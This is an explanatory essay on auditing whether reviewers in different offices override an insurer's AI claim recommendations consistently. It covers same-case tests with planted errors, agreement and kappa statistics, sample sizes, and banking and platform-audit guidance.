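A same-case test gives every office the same claims, which avoids the differences between offices' cases that adjustment can't fully remove. The auditor assembles a pool of claims, some where the AI's recommendation is right and some where it is wrong, and records how often each office overrides each kind. This gives h, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and f, the share of right recommendations they override, without waiting for outcomes.

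Mistakes the system has actually made are better material for wrong recommendations than closed claims with the correct answer reversed. A reversed answer may be absurd in a way that the system's real mistakes aren't, in which case reviewers would catch more planted errors than genuine ones. The pool should include several kinds of mistake, because two offices could be equally good at spotting misread dates but differ greatly in how well they spot forged bills.

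The FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2025) defines a lender's *self-test* as a check on its compliance with fair-lending law that creates information not available from its loan records. A same-case test also creates new information, because one office's records don't show how another office would have decided the same case. But it would meet the FDIC's definition only if the lender designed it to look for discrimination.

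Where the law allows, the auditor should mix the test claims with ordinary work. Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully, so an open test may not show how they usually work. Mixing in the test claims also keeps the proportion of errors realistic. If a reviewer handles 600 ordinary claims a month and 10% have wrong recommendations, adding 29 test claims, about half of them with wrong recommendations, raises the proportion only to about 12%. In a separate session where half the recommendations are wrong, reviewers may soon become more suspicious than they would be at work.

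The software must stop every decision on a hidden test claim before it affects a payment or triggers a letter, and the auditor must remove real customers' details from the claim. The insurer should tell staff in advance that test claims will appear over the coming months, without revealing which ones. If a country or office doesn't permit hidden tests even with this notice, an open test is still useful, provided every office takes it openly. Comparing an open test in Lyon with a hidden one in Porto wouldn't show whether their reviewers are consistent.

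Some reviewers will still recognise test claims, perhaps because the customer doesn't appear in another database. The auditor can ask reviewers afterwards which claims they suspected, and compare how long they spent on test claims and on ordinary claims of the same type. If Porto's reviewers spent twice as long on the test claims and Lyon's didn't, Porto's results probably overstate how well its reviewers normally perform. All offices should receive the test claims in the same weeks, so that one can't warn another.

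Translation can create a difference between offices that their reviewers did not cause. This may have happened when Taiwanese and American readers judged different versions of four phrases. One translator should translate each claim, and a second should compare the result with the original. The auditor can then test the translation by randomly giving bilingual reviewers either the French or the Portuguese version. If they override more often in one language, the text or its language is responsible for part of the gap between offices. If Portuguese law treats a claim differently, the auditor should give it a separate correct answer for Porto or leave it out of the pool.

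A stronger version of the test also measures what reviewers decide without a recommendation. Wang and Baiocchi show that hiding the recommendation on a random half of each reviewer's claims can give biased results if people change as they use a system. Someone who has relied on it for two years may decide differently without it from someone who has never used it. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the *skilling effect*. They also define a *habituation effect*, the difference between seeing advice after long use and seeing it for the first time. Their proposed design randomly assigns some people to use the system throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. The insurer could do this with new recruits in each office. It would be slow and expensive, but it could show whether Lyon's reviewers differ from Porto's because they have used the model for longer.

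### Scoring agreement

If reviewers agree less often between offices than within them, averaged over many claims, that points to a site effect. For example, ten reviewers in each office might judge the same claim, with eight overriding the recommendation in Lyon and three in Porto. Of the 45 possible pairs of reviewers within each office, 29 agree in Lyon and 24 in Porto, an average of 59%. Of the 100 pairs with one reviewer from each office, 38 agree.

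Agreement rates don't reveal small differences well, however. If reviewers override a claim with probability p in one office and q in the other, the expected gap between average within-office agreement and cross-office agreement is (p − q)². Override probabilities of 30% and 20% therefore produce a gap of only one percentage point. An auditor who wants to know whether Porto overrides more than Lyon should compare their override rates directly.

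Agreement is more useful than override rates for finding differences that cancel out in the rates. If Lyon overrides 80% of the recommendations on forged bills and 20% on misread dates, and Porto does the reverse, both override 50% of an equal mix. Agreement between reviewers at the same site is still 36 points higher than agreement between reviewers at different sites.

Auditors often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement that two people would reach by chance:

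κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree. The chance level, pₑ, is the agreement one would expect if each kept the same override rate but chose the cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. It can mislead when overrides are rare, as these two pairs show, each with 100 cases:

| | First pair | Second pair |
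|---|---|---|
| Both override | 45 | 5 |
| Both accept | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first reviewer overrides | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second reviewer overrides | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Both pairs disagree on ten cases, but the second pair's kappa is much lower because most of its cases call for acceptance. Comparing kappas from two offices' ordinary work could therefore make the office with the more accurate system look less consistent. The low kappa is still a warning, because the second pair agreed on only five of the 15 cases that at least one reviewer overrode. Reporting the counts shows this disagreement without the misleading comparison.

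Agreement scores don't show whether reviewers are right. If everyone in both offices accepts every recommendation, they agree perfectly and miss every error. The auditor should therefore report h and f alongside agreement, and treat high agreement with a low h as a shared failure. Managers who receive bonuses for consistency could produce this result by telling staff to follow the model. Keeping the scores out of bonuses would be safer, for much the same reason that a quota for overrides is a poor target.

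### How many cases and reviewers

To detect a difference between two offices that override 20% and 30% of recommendations, the auditor needs roughly this many independent cases per office:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.3, the result is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

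Judgments by the same reviewer aren't independent. If each reviewer judges 29 claims and the correlation between those judgments is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 28 × 0.05 = 2.4. The auditor then needs about 700 judgments per office, from 24 reviewers. A pool of 116 claims is enough if six reviewers in each office judge each claim.

Adding reviewers helps much more than adding cases:

| Reviewers per office | Cases each | Judgments per office |
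|---|---|---|
| 15 | 551 | 8,265 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 24 | 29 | 696 |
| 48 | 9 | 432 |

With ten reviewers, no number of cases is enough, because the office can never provide more information than 200 independent cases would (10 / 0.05). This limit applies if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about the office in general, including people it might hire later. If the question is only whether its ten current reviewers treat claims differently from the ten in another office, the auditor can test them all, and differences between them are no longer a source of sampling error. But the result may no longer hold after two of them leave.

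The same-case test may need somewhat fewer judgments than these figures suggest, since both offices receive the same claims. Estimating h takes more judgments, because only those on wrong recommendations count. To distinguish an h of 80% from 70%, each of the 24 reviewers would need to judge 29 wrong recommendations, or 58 test claims if half are wrong. In ordinary work, where the model might err on 5% of claims, each reviewer would need to handle about 580 claims, and experts would then have to find the errors.

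A sample of 29 claims is far too small for judging an individual reviewer. Someone whose long-run override rate is 20% could easily override anywhere from 5% to 35% of them, so managers shouldn't use the test to discipline anyone.

### Investigating a site that stands out

When an office's rate is unusual, the auditor should start with the explanations that are easiest to check. The office may have recorded small edits as overrides, missed an update or followed a local rule. One reviewer may also account for most of the difference. An undated answer on BankersOnline, a trade website, advises lenders to look for patterns in branches and for patterns caused by a single loan officer who thinks he or she knows better than the score.

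If none of these explains the rate, experts from other offices can review a sample of decisions without knowing where they came from. The sample has to include acceptances as well as overrides. Suppose an office overrides 300 of 1,000 recommendations. The experts examine 50 overrides and find 40 correct, then examine 50 acceptances and find three wrong. Scaling these results to all 1,000 recommendations gives an estimate of 240 errors caught, 42 missed and 60 needless overrides. The model was wrong on about 28% of claims, so improving it is a higher priority for this office than improving the reviewers, who caught 85% of its errors and overrode only 8% of its correct recommendations.

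The estimate of missed errors is uncertain. Three mistakes in a sample of 50 are compatible with a long-run rate of about 1% to 17%, so h could be anywhere from 67% to 96%. Acceptances usually far outnumber overrides, so the auditor should normally sample more of them.

Offices with unusually low override rates deserve the same attention as those with high ones. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) advises examiners that too many exceptions to a bank's lending policy can signal that standards have been relaxed without good reason, while no exceptions could mean that the policy is too broad. At the insurer, planting errors in the AI's recommendations would show whether an office that never overrides is getting excellent recommendations or has inattentive reviewers.

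### What bank supervisors expect

The 2026 handbook notes that some banks track exceptions by loan officer, broker or dealer, and recommends periodically comparing how loans with and without exceptions perform. According to the OCC's credit card handbook (2021), banks typically track overrides of credit scores by reason, sales channel, score band and the analyst who approved the credit, and generally set limits for both high-side and low-side overrides. The advice to compare branches comes from BankersOnline, not these handbooks, but a bank that records the analyst can usually work out the branch.

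The credit card handbook includes a sample report with invented figures. Its column headings describe every decision as an override, but the numbers make more sense as all applications, with a cut-off of 650. On that reading, the bank refused 110 of 1,160 applicants above the cut-off (9.5%) and approved 72 of 572 below it (12.6%). The handbook suggests that approved applicants just below the cut-off should do better than those just above it, presumably because an employee had a good reason to approve them. In the sample, the employees' reasons weren't good enough, since 8% of loans in the band just below the cut-off went bad, compared with 5% in the band just above.

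A bank could make the same comparison for each branch to find where staff use their discretion well. The comparison would work only for low-side overrides, because refused applicants have no loan to repay.

Consistency is also a legal matter for lenders. According to the handbook, excessive overrides may be a sign of illegal discrimination. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* says that unlawful disparities may result when lenders lack clear, consistently applied guidelines for second reviews. A branch with an ordinary override rate could still be approving low-scoring applicants from one ethnic group and refusing similar applicants from another, so auditors need to compare applicants as well as branches.

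Bank supervisors' advice on models has recently become less specific. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) listed inconsistent use of scores, including excessive overrides, among the problems examiners had found. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded that guidance in April 2026. The three federal bank regulators jointly replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which mentions records of exceptions but not overrides, sets no enforceable requirements and excludes generative and agentic AI. The detailed advice on overrides is in older handbooks, and the credit card handbook still cites guidance that the OCC has withdrawn.

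Banks have never had an official safe override rate either. BankersOnline reports a rumour that OCC examiners use a 10% guideline, but warns that it doesn't appear in their procedures. A bank that believed the rumour might stop overriding at 9%, regardless of what the remaining applications contained.

### What audits of online platforms cover

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors assess whether a platform meets its duties under the Act, including its duties to handle reports of illegal content in a "non-arbitrary" way, have qualified staff supervise decisions on appeals, and publish information about its moderators' training and languages.

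An auditor can check much of this from written procedures, training records and samples of individual decisions. The duty not to act arbitrarily comes closest to requiring consistency, but the Act doesn't oblige auditors to give two review centres the same posts. A platform could therefore receive a favourable opinion even if its centres would often decide the same post differently.

Platforms could run a same-case test more easily than the insurer, because they already have large stocks of old posts and many reviewers per language. TikTok could start with the two companies that have reviewed Maghrebi Arabic content for it in Tunisia, because it wouldn't have to translate anything.
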